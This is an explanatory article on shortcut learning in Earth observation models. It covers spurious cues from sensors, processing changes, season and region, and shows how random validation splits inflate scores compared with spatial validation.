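# Detecting shortcut learning in Earth observation models with interpretability and spatial validation

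## What is a shortcut in a model that reads satellite images?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a property of the input that a trained model relies on because it correlated with the right answer in the training data, even though it isn't part of what the answer means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes two standard examples. Some image classifiers recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, because they learned to rely on the grass. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but poorly on scans from new ones, because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate.

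Earth observation (EO) models can also learn shortcuts. An EO model is a machine-learning model that uses satellite or aerial measurements to predict something about the Earth's surface, such as whether a spot is forest, which crop grows there, or whether an earthquake damaged a building. The output is usually a map. Governments use such maps to follow wildfires, plan for floods and report greenhouse gas emissions (Koldasbayeva, Tregubova et al., 2023, *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice*), so a shortcut in the model can affect policy.

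### Satellite images as data

A satellite image is a grid of measurements with a height, a width and a number of channels (Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues, *Mission Critical*, 2024). Each cell, or pixel, covers one patch of ground, and each channel, or spectral band, records one range of wavelengths. A phone camera has three bands (red, green and blue). The European Sentinel-2 satellites record 13, including infrared bands in which living leaves stand out from dry ones.

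Sentinel-2 measures reflected sunlight, so it can't see the ground through clouds or in darkness. Sentinel-1, a radar satellite, emits microwaves and measures what comes back. It works through cloud, and its two channels respond more to the roughness and wetness of a surface than to its colour. Satellite sensors trade off pixel size against revisit time. The WorldView-3 satellite takes images with pixels 0.3 metres wide but seldom photographs the same place, while the MODIS instrument covers the same ground every day with pixels 500 metres wide.

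Even when a satellite passes over on a regular schedule, clouds leave irregular gaps in its record. Analysts therefore often reduce a year of images to one cloud-free picture, called an annual composite, for instance by taking the median of each pixel's clear readings. Jaffer, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *TESSERA* that compositing obscures the seasonal changes in vegetation that many maps depend on. A rice paddy and a pasture, for example, can look alike in July and quite different in May. Weather can also affect the composites. If one valley had clear skies only in spring and the next only in autumn, their composites would differ even if the land were the same.

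### Labels, models and embeddings

A satellite label belongs to a place and a date, not to a particular image as in a photo collection, so a researcher has to choose which images to pair with it. Some labels come from people who visited the site, some from interpreters who look at detailed images on a screen, and some from older maps. Field visits are expensive, so the labels they produce are few and tend to be clustered. Rolf and colleagues add that even the large annotated image collections cover the populated parts of the Global North more densely than the rest of the world. Mapmakers set aside some of the best labels as reference data, which are of better quality than the map and are used to judge it.

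Labels cover only a tiny fraction of the world's land, which holds nearly 1.5 trillion pixels at a pixel size of 10 metres. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of 2,556 points to evaluate its model on cropland in sub-Saharan Africa.

One answer to the scarcity is to train a large model on mostly unlabelled measurements first and then reuse what it computes. Such a model summarises a place as a vector of numbers, called an embedding, which other models often take as input. *Earth Embeddings* (Stewart, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from models that users must run themselves towards ready-made embeddings that they can download. The cropland study *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) shows the usual workflow. The researchers download a vector of 64 numbers for each pixel and year, then train a classifier to decide from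 that vector, without using the raw reflectance, whether the pixel is cropland.

Those 64 numbers come from AlphaEarth Foundations, a model from Google and Google DeepMind. Its training data include optical and radar images, laser height measurements, climate data, gravity fields, elevation and Wikipedia text, according to *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (2026). The model uses a pixel's surroundings to help summarise it. Google has published annual embeddings for 2017 to 2025 and committed to adding further years, but it has not released the model's weights.

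Tessera, from a group led by the University of Cambridge, works one pixel at a time and uses only Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data, as *Temporal Sensitivity Analysis of Tessera Embeddings* (2026) explains. It summarises each pixel's year in an embedding of 128 numbers. Training draws two random samples of 40 clear observations from that year and pushes the network towards the same embedding for both, so that the result should not depend on which days happened to be cloudless. *TESSERA v2* (Ball, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor whose embeddings keep 92% of their full performance when cut to 16 numbers. The research institute Ai2 released another set of global embeddings, OlmoEarth v1.3, in October 2026.

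The large model may preserve a misleading signal in the embedding, and the small classifier may then rely on it. The individual numbers in an embedding have no labels, so a user cannot tell from them what information it holds. To investigate, researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

### Spurious cues and shortcuts

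A spurious cue is an input property that correlates with the label in a dataset but is not part of what the label means. It becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it to make predictions. The distinction is useful because a model may ignore most of the spurious cues in its data. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), on finding storm-cloud tops in weather-satellite images, cites a 2017 result by Calude and Longo that all datasets contain spurious correlations.

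*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spurious correlations formally. A task maps some of a dataset's features, the inputs, to a target. The relevant inputs are those that solve the task in the intended way, and any correlation between the target and another input is spurious, however strong it is. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, in which the spurious attribute has to appear alongside more than one label. The wider definition seems better for satellite work. If every image of a damaged building came from one satellite and every image of an intact one from another, the sensor would match the label perfectly. That correlation would be spurious under the wider definition but not the narrower one, and no test within that dataset could separate the sensor from the label.

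Spurious correlations can be world-induced or sampling-induced. World-induced correlations exist on the ground. For example, timber plantations often stand on flat land because machines can work there, and even a flawless survey would find this. Sampling-induced correlations come from how people gathered the data. If a survey team labelled farms during the dry season and took its non-farm examples from wet-season images, season would correlate with the label even though no such relation exists in the landscape. Better sampling removes the second kind but not the first. Most sampling-induced correlations are accidental, but researchers sometimes introduce one on purpose to test whether a method can handle it.

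A model that has learned either kind of shortcut can appear to work well. Geirhos and colleagues sort the decision rules a model could adopt into nested groups. The largest contains every rule, including useless ones. Within it are the rules that fit the training data, then those that also work on new samples from the same source, and finally those that still work when the data change in ways that should not matter. Shortcuts are the rules that work on new samples from the same source but fail on changed data. In the accompanying toy example, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of a picture and moons in the other two corners. A network learned to classify the shapes by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes moved. Shape, position and size all fitted the training pictures equally well, so nothing in the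 data identified shape as the intended rule.

Models often learn the wrong rule because training gives them images and labels, but no explanation of what makes a forest a forest, and rewards a low average error. If a spurious cue is easier to learn or less noisy than the real signal, the model relies on the cue. Bigger models and datasets have not solved this. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reviews evidence that foundation models with billions of parameters still learn such cues, and that training without labels does not prevent it.

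### A worked example

In the plantation example, a team wants to separate timber plantations from natural forest and has equally many images of each. In the training region, 95% of the images show either a plantation on flat ground or natural forest on a hillside. In the rest of the country only 50% do, so slope is unrelated to the label there. The true signal is the pattern of the canopy, with its regular planting rows. It is hard to make out at this pixel size and gives the right answer in 80% of images everywhere.

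| | Random test set, training region | New region |
|---|---|---|
| Model that uses slope | 95% | 50% |
| Model that uses canopy | 80% | 80% |

The first column comes from a random split, which divides the labelled data into training and test sets without regard to location. Anyone choosing between the models by that column would pick the slope model, which scores 15 points higher there but 30 points lower in the rest of the country. A spatial split, which keeps test locations a set distance from training locations or in a different region, could reverse that choice, provided the cue does not extend into the held-out area.

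Giving the model access to the canopy does not help. If the errors of slope and canopy are independent within each class, then in the training region slope alone is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of images, and canopy alone is right in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. When the two disagree, slope is almost five times as likely to be right. The most accurate rule for the training region therefore always follows slope, and a model that learns this rule is 95% accurate there but 50% accurate in the new region. In the new region, slope and canopy disagree in half of all images, and canopy is right in four out of five of those.

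The home test can reveal the shortcut, because about 50 of its 1,000 images break the pattern. The slope model gets all of these wrong, while the canopy model gets about 40 right, but a single overall score hides this. The slope model can still be the better choice for some maps. If a share *s* of the final map lies outside the training region, the slope model's average accuracy is 95 − 45*s* per cent, which falls below the canopy model's 80 once *s* passes one third.

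### Why nearby places resemble each other

The cue in the example held across a whole region and then stopped. Cues on land often behave this way because of spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other more than distant ones. The geographer Waldo Tobler made this the first law of geography in 1970. *Applying multiple testing procedures to detect change in East African vegetation* (2014) quotes the law as "near things are more related than distant things". Soil, rainfall and temperature change gradually, and so does the vegetation that depends on them. Koldasbayeva and colleagues point out that the usual machine-learning methods assume observations are independent, but neighbouring pixels are not.

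Semivariance measures the effect. For a given distance, take all pairs of points that far apart, square the difference between the two values in each pair, average the squares and halve the result. In symbols:

γ(h) = (1 / 2N(h)) · Σ (Z(xᵢ) − Z(xᵢ + h))²

Here Z(xᵢ) is the value at location xᵢ, h is the distance, N(h) is the number of pairs at that distance, and the sum runs over those pairs. The formula works for anything that has a location; *Dialetto, ma Quanto Dialetto?* (2024) applies it to dialects. Some papers leave out the factor of ½, which doubles every value but doesn't change the shape.

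Suppose three pairs of pixels 100 metres apart differ in a greenness index by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Their semivariance is the sum of the squared differences, 0.0056, divided by 2 × 3, or about 0.0009. For three pairs 10 kilometres apart that differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the semivariance is about 0.023, or 25 times as much. Plotted against distance, semivariance typically rises and then levels off at a value called the sill. The curve reaches the sill at a distance called the range, beyond which points are effectively uncorrelated. The curve usually starts a little above zero, at a value called the nugget, because of measurement error and variation over very short distances.

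The range is the distance beyond which one place no longer helps predict another. In *Using Machine Learning to generate an open-access cropland map from satellite images* (2022), a study of the Indian Himalayan region, researchers computed the curve from 2,000 training pixels and found a range of 3 to 5 kilometres. They concluded that validation data should be at least that far from the training data, but acknowledged that the edges of their own test blocks were sometimes closer.

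### When a model moves to a new place

Statisticians use two terms for the change between the training region and the rest of the country. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of the inputs x, between training and use. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of a label y given the inputs.

*Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) gives a land-cover example of covariate shift. It splits EuroSAT, a collection of European satellite images in ten land-cover classes, along a line of longitude, then trains on the western half and tests on the eastern. A wheat field has the same label on both sides of the line, but the soils, climates and field sizes differ. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that concept shift can occur where classes depend on a frame of reference. "Forest" is such a class. If one country counts land as forest from 10% tree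 cover and its neighbour from 30%, a pixel with 20% cover is forest in the first country but not in the second, even if the image is the same.

Under strict definitions, covariate shift and concept shift cannot occur together. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the exchange of gases and water between land and air, drops that condition because real shifts usually mix both, and it measures each separately. For covariate shift, the researchers train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs; the better it does, the larger the shift. For concept shift, they reweight the test data to correct for the difference in inputs and record how much the error still rises.

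In the plantation example, the kind of shift depends on the model's inputs. For a model that receives only slope, the move to the new region is a concept shift, because the chance that flat forest is a plantation falls from 95% to 50%, even though the definition of "plantation" stays the same. If the inputs also included a perfect view of the canopy, they would determine the label in both regions. The move would then be pure covariate shift, in which natural forest on flat land, rare in the training region, becomes common. Mapmakers sometimes publish an area of applicability, the part of a map where inputs are similar enough to the training data for the estimated error to hold. Comparing inputs in this way will flag the wheat field on unfamiliar soil, but it can miss the flat forest, because flat forest was common in the training data.

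Actual drops in performance tend to be smaller than in the example. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight large pretrained EO models on 11 tasks, under changes that included new places, dates, sensors and scales. The models did around 20% worse on the changed data whatever their size or training method, and they were about as robust as general-purpose vision models. These results don't show how much of the drop comes from shortcuts and how much from inputs that were merely unfamiliar.

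### When context is evidence

Strictly defined, a spurious cue is one that is not part of what the label means, which includes many cues that improve maps. Elevation is not part of what "spruce" means, but spruce replaces beech higher up in the Alps, so using elevation would improve a map there. Definitions of a shortcut in the literature differ on such cases. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fails on changed data, so a cue that never fails is not one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines shortcuts relative to the task and leaves the user to decide which features are relevant.

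For a map, a relation is in practice a shortcut if there is no reason to expect it to hold where the model will be used. Spruce follows elevation because temperature falls with height, which will also be true in the next valley. The farms near the road followed the dry season because of a survey team's schedule, which gives no reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. The same model can use slope as reasonable evidence for plantations on a map of the training region and as a shortcut on a map of the whole country. The training data alone can't show whether a relation is a shortcut, because they are the same in both cases.

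Whether a cue is a shortcut also depends on the purpose of the map. Neighbouring buildings usually share the same level of damage after a disaster, so a model that judges a house partly by its street will be right more often. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) states that such context helps on average but hurts for buildings whose damage differs from their neighbours'. That may be acceptable for estimating how many houses a district has lost, but a rescue team looking for the one collapsed house in an intact street needs the model to get that house right.

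Embeddings carry context whether or not the user wants it. In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained simple models to guess the coordinates of 284 solar farms in eight European countries from the farms' embeddings. They chose solar farms because the panels look much the same everywhere, and they kept farms within 25 kilometres of each other on the same side of the split. The average error was 1,350 kilometres for random guessing, 392 for predictions from a single Sentinel-2 pixel, 236 to 257 for Tessera embeddings and 180 for AlphaEarth embeddings.

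Four fifths of the farms were in Spain, so part of the result may reflect differences between countries. The researchers do not claim that the vectors store the coordinates themselves, but the vectors still give a classifier rough information about where an image was taken. The classifier can then learn that one region is mostly cropland without learning what cropland looks like. Zhang and colleagues regard this location information as useful for climate mapping but potentially harmful in a worldwide search for similar places.

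## Which misleading cues do satellite images carry?

A misleading cue must affect the pixels and occur more often with one class than another in the labelled data. In satellite images, such cues mostly come from the sensor and its data processing, the season, or the region. On a map, sensor cues often follow straight lines unrelated to the land, while seasonal cues tend to follow image dates and regional cues tend to follow the places where people collected labels.

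### Orbits, tiles and observation counts

A satellite records the ground in long strips, or swaths. The European Space Agency (ESA) delivers Sentinel-2 data in fixed square tiles, which are 109.8 kilometres wide, overlap their neighbours by about 10 kilometres and don't match the swaths. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products*, a map-making guide by Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026), points out that one orbit may cover a tile completely and another only part of it. Two places in the same tile can therefore have quite different numbers of images in a year.

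Pixels near the edge of a swath also differ in value, because the satellite views them at a slant and the brightness of most surfaces depends on the viewing angle. Processing has added other flaws, several of which are listed in the change log in ESA's *Processing Baseline*. ESA reduced a jagged pattern at the edges of images in November 2018. In May 2019 it changed a terrain correction that had produced steps between neighbouring tiles on gently sloping land, and in March 2021 it corrected a light halo along the edges of swaths. Images processed before each fix kept the flaw until ESA reprocessed them.

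Sentinel-1's radar looks sideways, so a northward pass and a southward pass view a hillside from different directions. Large parts of Africa, Australia, Russia, Canada and the eastern Americas get passes in only one direction, according to Sialelli and colleagues. The number of radar images also varies over time because one Sentinel-1 satellite failed, leaving large gaps in the record.

These cues mislead a classifier only when they correlate with a label. Suppose a team collects its mangrove labels in a reserve where two swaths overlap and its labels for other wetlands where there is only one swath. The mangrove pixels will have about twice as many observations. If the model's inputs reflect that count at all, the model can use it to separate the two classes. If it does, the mangroves on the map will stop at a straight line where the overlap ends.

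### The seams in Tessera's embeddings

The first version of Tessera, an embedding model that works one pixel at a time, carried traces of how the images were collected and processed. It always passed 40 observations per pixel to its network, dropping some if the pixel had more than 40 in the year and repeating some if it had fewer. When Ball and colleagues displayed the embeddings around London as a colour image, stripes ran along the satellites' tracks and sharp steps appeared at the borders between processing areas.

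They traced the steps to their source in four stages:

1. They drew the boundaries of Sentinel-2's tiles and of Sentinel-1's northward and southward passes over the picture. Many of the steps lay on these boundaries and not on borders between types of land.
2. They worked out where steps were likely. Tessera computes embeddings in cells of 0.1 degrees, which near London measure about 11 by 7 kilometres. They flagged each cell that a Sentinel-1 boundary crossed and in which the number of valid Sentinel-1 observations varied by more than 50. A cell on a boundary with 60 observations at one corner and 115 at another would qualify.
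3. They examined a representative flagged cell and found a sharp step in its embeddings.
4. They mapped the observation count in the same cell. The count changed steeply, and the step in the embeddings lay where it did.

The last stage provides most of the evidence. A step in the embeddings could also come from a real border, such as the edge of a wood, but a real border is unlikely to fall exactly where the number of radar images changes. Ball and colleagues conclude that different numbers of valid Sentinel-1 observations gave the first version's embeddings different statistics. They base this on one representative cell, where the step and the change in image count are in the same place. They don't report how many flagged or unflagged cells contained a step, so the threshold of 50 can serve as a warning level but has no measured error rate. They also didn't test whether any classifier trained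 on the embeddings relied on the steps.

The second version of Tessera uses every valid observation. For each pixel, the program picks the shortest sequence length from 16, 32, 48 and so on that fits all the observations, then fills the remaining places with repeated observations spaced evenly through the year. A pixel with 40 observations gets a sequence of 48, with eight repeats. The network now trains on random samples of 8 or 16 observations instead of 40. The released models are small ones that Ball and colleagues trained to imitate a network with two billion parameters.

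The steps and stripes don't appear in the new picture of the same area, although the Thames and the edge of the city stay sharp. The new embeddings also change less from year to year where the land cover is stable. After logging, the new embeddings settle to a clean baseline, while the old ones stay noisy. Several things changed at once, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. A colour picture shows only three values per pixel, so a weaker trace of the count could remain elsewhere in the 128 numbers.

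Benchmark scores barely reflected the problem. Ball and colleagues compared separate networks for northward and southward radar passes with a single network for both. The two designs averaged 0.701 and 0.704 across three mapping tasks, a difference within the noise. They chose the single network because it visibly reduced the seams between neighbouring passes.

### The Sentinel-2 change of January 2022

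In January 2022 ESA introduced a new version of its Sentinel-2 processing, baseline 04.00, which shifted the stored value of every band. Satellite archives store reflectance, the share of sunlight that a surface sends back, as whole numbers. Sialelli and colleagues give the conversions:

before: reflectance = stored value / 10,000

since: reflectance = (stored value − 1,000) / 10,000

Enache, Louis and colleagues explain in *Copernicus Sentinel-2 Collection-1* (2023), a paper by ESA staff and contractors, that the offset preserves the slightly negative measurements that noise can produce over very dark surfaces. The old format cut these values off at zero. The change was harmless for anyone who updated the formula, but *Sentinel-2 product upgrade*, a notice from the regional data hub Copernicus Australasia, warned of "a high risk" that it would affect processing and the resulting products.

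Missing the change has a large effect. For example, a healthy crop might reflect 5% of red light and 40% of near-infrared light. A common greenness index divides the difference between the two by their sum, which gives 0.35 / 0.45, or 0.78. Applying the old formula to a new image produces no error message, but it gives reflectances of 15% and 50%. The index then falls to 0.35 / 0.65, or 0.54, a value typical of much thinner vegetation.

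The shift is correlated with a label whenever the label is correlated with the date. Suppose a team trains a model to find cleared forest from pairs of images. If most examples of clearing come from pairs that span January 2022 and most examples of intact forest come from earlier pairs, the false drop in greenness will be correlated with clearing. On a map, the error would cover whole images and end at their borders. Changes in satellite products have also produced false trends in environmental records, as a later section describes.

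ESA has since reprocessed the whole archive, finishing in 2024 according to Sialelli and colleagues. The archive is now consistent, but an image's date no longer shows which formula applies, so users have to read the processing version in the file's metadata. Some platforms, including Google Earth Engine in its harmonised collections, subtract the offset in advance. A user who subtracts it again turns the crop's red reflectance from 5% into −5%. A team that trained a model on images downloaded in 2021 can download the same scenes today and get stored values 1,000 higher.

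The same update raised Sentinel-2B's visible and near-infrared values by 1.1% to match its twin, Sentinel-2A. For a surface that reflects 40% of the light, this changes the measured reflectance by less than half a percentage point, while a missed offset changes it by ten points. Enache and colleagues checked the correction over desert sites, where the ground hardly changes. The reprocessed values were about 1.1% higher than the originals for Sentinel-2B, as intended, and differed by less than 0.5% for Sentinel-2A.

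### The gaps in Landsat 7

The American satellite Landsat 7 scanned the ground in lines across its path. The scan line corrector, the part that kept those lines in order, failed on 31 May 2003, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) in *Landsat 7 scan line corrector-off gap-filled product development* (2005). Every later image has wedge-shaped gaps that add up to about 22% of its area. According to USGS, a strip about 22 kilometres wide down the middle is nearly complete, and the gaps widen to between 390 and 450 metres at the sides.

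Analysts often fill the gaps with pixels from an image taken on another day. The gaps are evenly spaced but fall in different places in each scene, according to USGS's *Gap Phase Statistic Calculator*, so two images together may cover the whole area or only 78% of it. A filled June image of a deciduous forest can contain narrow stripes of October forest. An analyst can recognise these stripes on a map because they are parallel, widest at the sides of the scene and absent from the middle.

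Unfilled gaps can be harder to notice. Sialelli and colleagues report that USGS marked missing data as −9,999 in the older Landsat collection, which stands out in any summary of the values, but marks it as 0 in the current one. The standard formula converts 0 to a reflectance of −0.2, which most software treats as an ordinary dark pixel. A classifier that has learned that water is dark could then map the gaps as water. The position of survey plots could also link gaps to a label. If the wetland plots lie at the side of the scene and the dry plots near the middle, missing or filled-in pixels will be correlated with the wetland label.

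### Cloud, haze and shadow

Clouds affect images in two ways. They hide some dates, and those that the software misses change the values that remain.

Dates hidden by clouds can have a large effect on a composite. Suppose a field has a greenness of 0.2 in seven months of the year and 0.8 in the other five. With a clear image for every month, the median is 0.2. If clouds remove three of the seven bare months, the median of the nine remaining images is 0.8. Two identical fields would then have composites that differ by a factor of four because one had a cloudier winter.

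Cloud-detection software can make recorded cloud cover depend on land cover. Ball and colleagues found that the cloud mask supplied with Sentinel-2 images misses some thin high cloud and sometimes marks bright but valid surfaces as cloud. Enache and colleagues acknowledge the errors on bright objects and expect the reprocessed archive to reduce them. If the mask removes more dates over sand, pale soil or bright roofs than over forest, the number of valid observations becomes a cue for those surfaces. That number also depends on the processing version. The reprocessed archive generally marks more cloud than the old one, partly because the software now adds a margin around each cloud. When the sun is low, the share of an image assigned to a given class can differ by up to 25% between versions.

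Clouds in an image can lead a model to predict the wrong class with high confidence. Gawlikowski, Ebel and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Effects of Clouds on Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, trained five neural networks on cloud-free Sentinel-2 images from around the world, each showing one of ten land-cover types. They then tested the networks on clear and cloudy images of the same places. Average accuracy fell from 0.61–0.75 on the clear images to 0.26–0.32 on the cloudy ones, but the networks' confidence fell much less. Part of the drop in accuracy was unavoidable, because clouds hid the ground completely in some images. Other errors occurred when most of the ground was visible. Cloud covered only 19% of one cropland image, but its shadow darkened much of the rest, and the network classified the scene as water. In another image, clouds hid most of a lake and left a few buildings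 visible at the edge. The network classified it as urban with 86% confidence, close to the 90% it had given to water in the clear image.

These networks had never received a cloudy image in training, so the result shows how they handle unfamiliar input, not that they had learned cloud as a cue. The water error does suggest that they treated large, dark, even areas as water, which fails when a shadow falls on a field. Models that use a whole year of images may be less vulnerable. Ball and colleagues rebuilt their training data with a better cloud mask, and the average score barely changed (0.697 against 0.694). They suggest that cloudy values differ so much from clear ones that the network can give them little weight on its own.

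### Season

The same field looks different in March and July, so the pixels of an image contain information about its date. The angle of the sun also changes with the date, which alters the brightness of a surface even when the surface has not changed. For many maps, the seasonal pattern is the main evidence for the class, so it is difficult to remove misleading date cues without losing useful seasonal information.

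An experiment by Ball and colleagues suggests how much a model can depend on dates. They trained versions of their network that differed only in how they encoded time. The average score on three mapping tasks was 0.699 when each observation was labeled with its day of the year, but 0.507 when the network was given only the order of the observations.

Seasonal cues can become tied to labels when a field campaign lasts only a few weeks. Suppose a team visits farms in May, when winter wheat is green and maize fields are still mostly bare soil, and pairs each field with an image from that month. A classifier can learn that green means wheat and bare means maize, and it will score well on other fields from the same campaign. By late July, farmers have harvested the wheat and the maize is green, so the model would label each crop as the other. Over a large area the error would be uneven, because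 crops in warmer valleys develop several weeks earlier than those in colder ones, and the false border between wheat and maize might follow a contour line or the edge of a satellite pass.

A labelling campaign that covers a single year has a similar weakness. If all the cropland labels come from an unusually wet year, irrigated and rain-fed fields may look alike in the training data, so a model can separate them only by another cue, such as distance from a river. The model would then use the same rule to map a dry year, even though the crops themselves would show the difference.

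Mapmakers often try to control for season by using only images from the time when trees are in leaf, which they must know for each place. Sialelli and colleagues explain that the satellite products that estimate this time assume at most two growing cycles a year, so they fail where farmers grow three crops a year. The distinction between leaf-on and leaf-off seasons comes from temperate forests and doesn't carry over to the tropics. WorldCereal, a global crop map, instead uses crop calendars, which give the growing seasons of each region's main crops. An error in a calendar would shift a region's whole time window, and the map could then change abruptly at the region's border.

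Calendar years can also cause mismatches between labels and satellite data. In the Southern Hemisphere, a summer crop grows from the end of one year into the next, so an annual embedding for 2024 combines the end of one season with the start of another. If a farmer grew soy in the first season and maize in the second, the label "soy, 2024" matches only part of the measurements. A labelling team from the Northern Hemisphere might not notice, because the main season there usually fits inside one calendar year.

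Restricting images to one season can also remove useful information. Sialelli and colleagues cite a study in which tree-height estimates improved when the model received both summer and winter images. They cite another in which early-spring images were more useful than summer ones for estimating forest biomass in Finland, because snow made the vegetation stand out. Ball and colleagues found that seasonal detail also mattered for evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants release into the air. Embeddings of a full year scored 0.51, and embeddings of single months from the same model scored 0.69. Yearly summaries hide some seasonal cues, but they can also hide useful signal, as they did in this task.

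A model can also learn a seasonal shortcut before it is trained on labels. Ball and colleagues write that when Tessera's two training samples hold only a few dates each, the network can match them using simple summary statistics, without learning how the vegetation develops. To prevent this, they blend the inputs of two different pixels and require the embedding of the blended input to match a blend of the two pixels' embeddings. When the developers of Tessera's first version removed this step, the score for mapping Austrian crops fell from 77.3 to 66.2.

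### Region

Sialelli and colleagues note that taking one training sample per label passes any geographic bias in the labels on to the model. If most cropland labels come from a few countries with large rectangular fields on dark soil, and most labels for other land come from elsewhere, then field size and soil colour will correlate with cropland in the data. A model that learns these cues will do well on held-out labels from the same countries, but may miss much of the cropland in a country with small, irregular plots on red soil. Similarly, if all the labelled farms are in places with cool winters, a model may use winter dormancy to identify farms and so miss those in the tropics.

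Models can infer an image's region in several ways. Soil and climate affect the reflectance directly, and embeddings carry rough information about location, as the solar-farm experiment showed. Radar data also give clues, since a pixel with only one of the two pass directions is more likely to lie in some parts of the world than in others. Some models receive the location itself. WorldCereal's developers shift latitude and longitude at random during training, which should make it harder for the model to memorise exact places but doesn't hide the broad region. On a smaller scale, a model can use the surroundings as a cue, for example by judging a building's damage from the street around it.

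Taking an equal number of samples from each grid cell prevents the most heavily labelled areas from dominating, but a grid based on degrees oversamples high latitudes. A cell of one degree by one degree covers about 12,300 square kilometres at the equator and about 2,000 at 80 degrees north, so equal sampling would give the far north six times the density of the tropics. Sialelli and colleagues recommend cells of equal area or weights that correct for the difference, but neither provides labels for countries that have none.

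A regional cue is harder to recognise on a map than a seam or a stripe. It may appear as a class that becomes rare just beyond the border of a well-labelled country, but farming does change at some borders because subsidies or land ownership differ. More often the change is gradual, follows soil or rainfall, and looks like ordinary geography. Transfer tests give some evidence that regional differences matter in practice. Stewart and colleagues cite a benchmark on farms in the United States in which Google's embeddings were competitive for predicting crop yield and mapping farming practices when the model was trained and tested in the same area, but less robust when it was moved to a new one. As with the EarthShift results, the cause could be a shortcut or unfamiliar soils and crops.

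## Why does a good test score fail to reveal a shortcut?

Developers usually test a model on labelled data held back from training. If they split the data at random, most of the test data comes from the same fields, forests and images as the training data. A cue that works only in those places then raises the test score too, so the model can score well and still fail a few dozen kilometres away.

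### How a random split rewards a local cue twice

Suppose a team labels 100 forest stands, each measuring 1 km by 1 km, half of them plantations. At a pixel size of 10 metres, that makes a million labelled pixels. The team trains a model on a random 80% of the pixels and tests it on the rest.

1. The split puts pixels from every stand on both sides. A test pixel has eight neighbours, and the chance that none of them is a training pixel is 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 400,000.
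2. Because of spatial autocorrelation, these neighbours usually look much like the test pixel and have the same label. They also come from the same images, so they have the same haze, viewing angle and number of observations.
3. Suppose thin haze lay over most of the plantations when the satellite passed. Haze then separates the two classes in the training data, and a model that uses it makes fewer training errors.
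4. The test pixels lie under the same haze and have the same labels, so the haze gives the right answer again and the test score rises as well.
5. The team then maps the rest of the country, where haze has nothing to do with plantations, and the model fails.

The large test set also makes the score look precise. If the 200,000 test pixels were independent, a score of 95% would have a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. But if the model tends to get a whole stand right or wrong, the team has closer to 100 independent observations, and the standard error is about 2.2 points.

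Models that use a window around each location can receive the same measurements in training and testing. *Morphology-Guided Cross-Task Coupling for Joint Building Height and Footprint Estimation* (2026) describes a model that estimates building height in a grid cell from a window of 9 by 9 cells. Under a random split, about 80% of a test cell's 80 neighbours would be training cells. The researchers instead divided the area into wedge-shaped sectors, so training and test windows overlap only near sector boundaries.

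How much a random split inflates the score depends on where the labels are. If they are scattered at random over the whole mapped area, test points are about as far from the training data as the rest of the map is, and the score is a reasonable estimate. Field labels are seldom spread this way. In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) simulated mapping forest biomass in the Amazon basin. Random validation became too optimistic when the training points were clustered, because the test points were then much closer to training points than most of the map was. Statisticians still dispute whether spatial validation is the right fix, since it can be too pessimistic.

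### Forest biomass in central Africa

*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) measured the inflation on an unusually large set of field data. Forestry crews had measured 11.8 million trees in more than 190,000 plots across five countries. The researchers converted these measurements to above-ground biomass, the dry weight of living trees per hectare, and averaged the plots within pixels one kilometre wide. They then removed pixels with few plots, thin cover or recent clearing, which left 28,225 pixels.

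They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on nine variables from the MODIS satellite instrument and 27 on climate, terrain and soil. In a random test, they split the pixels into ten groups at random and predicted each group with a model trained on the other nine. In a spatial test, they split the pixels into 44 geographic clusters up to 150 kilometres across and predicted each cluster with a model trained on the others.

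| | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random test | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Spatial test | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the average everywhere | – | 82 |

R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, so in the random test the model appears to account for about half of the variation. Its typical error there is 31% lower than if it always predicted the average. In the spatial test, it is only about 5% lower.

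A third test showed how the score depends on distance from the training data. The researchers predicted 1,000 pixels one at a time, each time removing all training data within a set radius of that pixel. R² was 0.50 with no radius, about 0.15 at 50 kilometres and almost zero beyond 100. Biomass was autocorrelated over about 120 kilometres, roughly the distance over which the model's skill faded.

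Next they trained a model on latitude and longitude alone, and it did about as well as the full model at every radius. They also reversed the task and predicted each pixel's coordinates from the 36 satellite and environmental variables, with a typical error of about 25 kilometres. The variables therefore identify a location well enough for a model to predict biomass from the values of nearby plots. A common diagnostic did not reveal this, because the model's errors showed no spatial pattern under the random test, which an analyst would normally take as a good sign.

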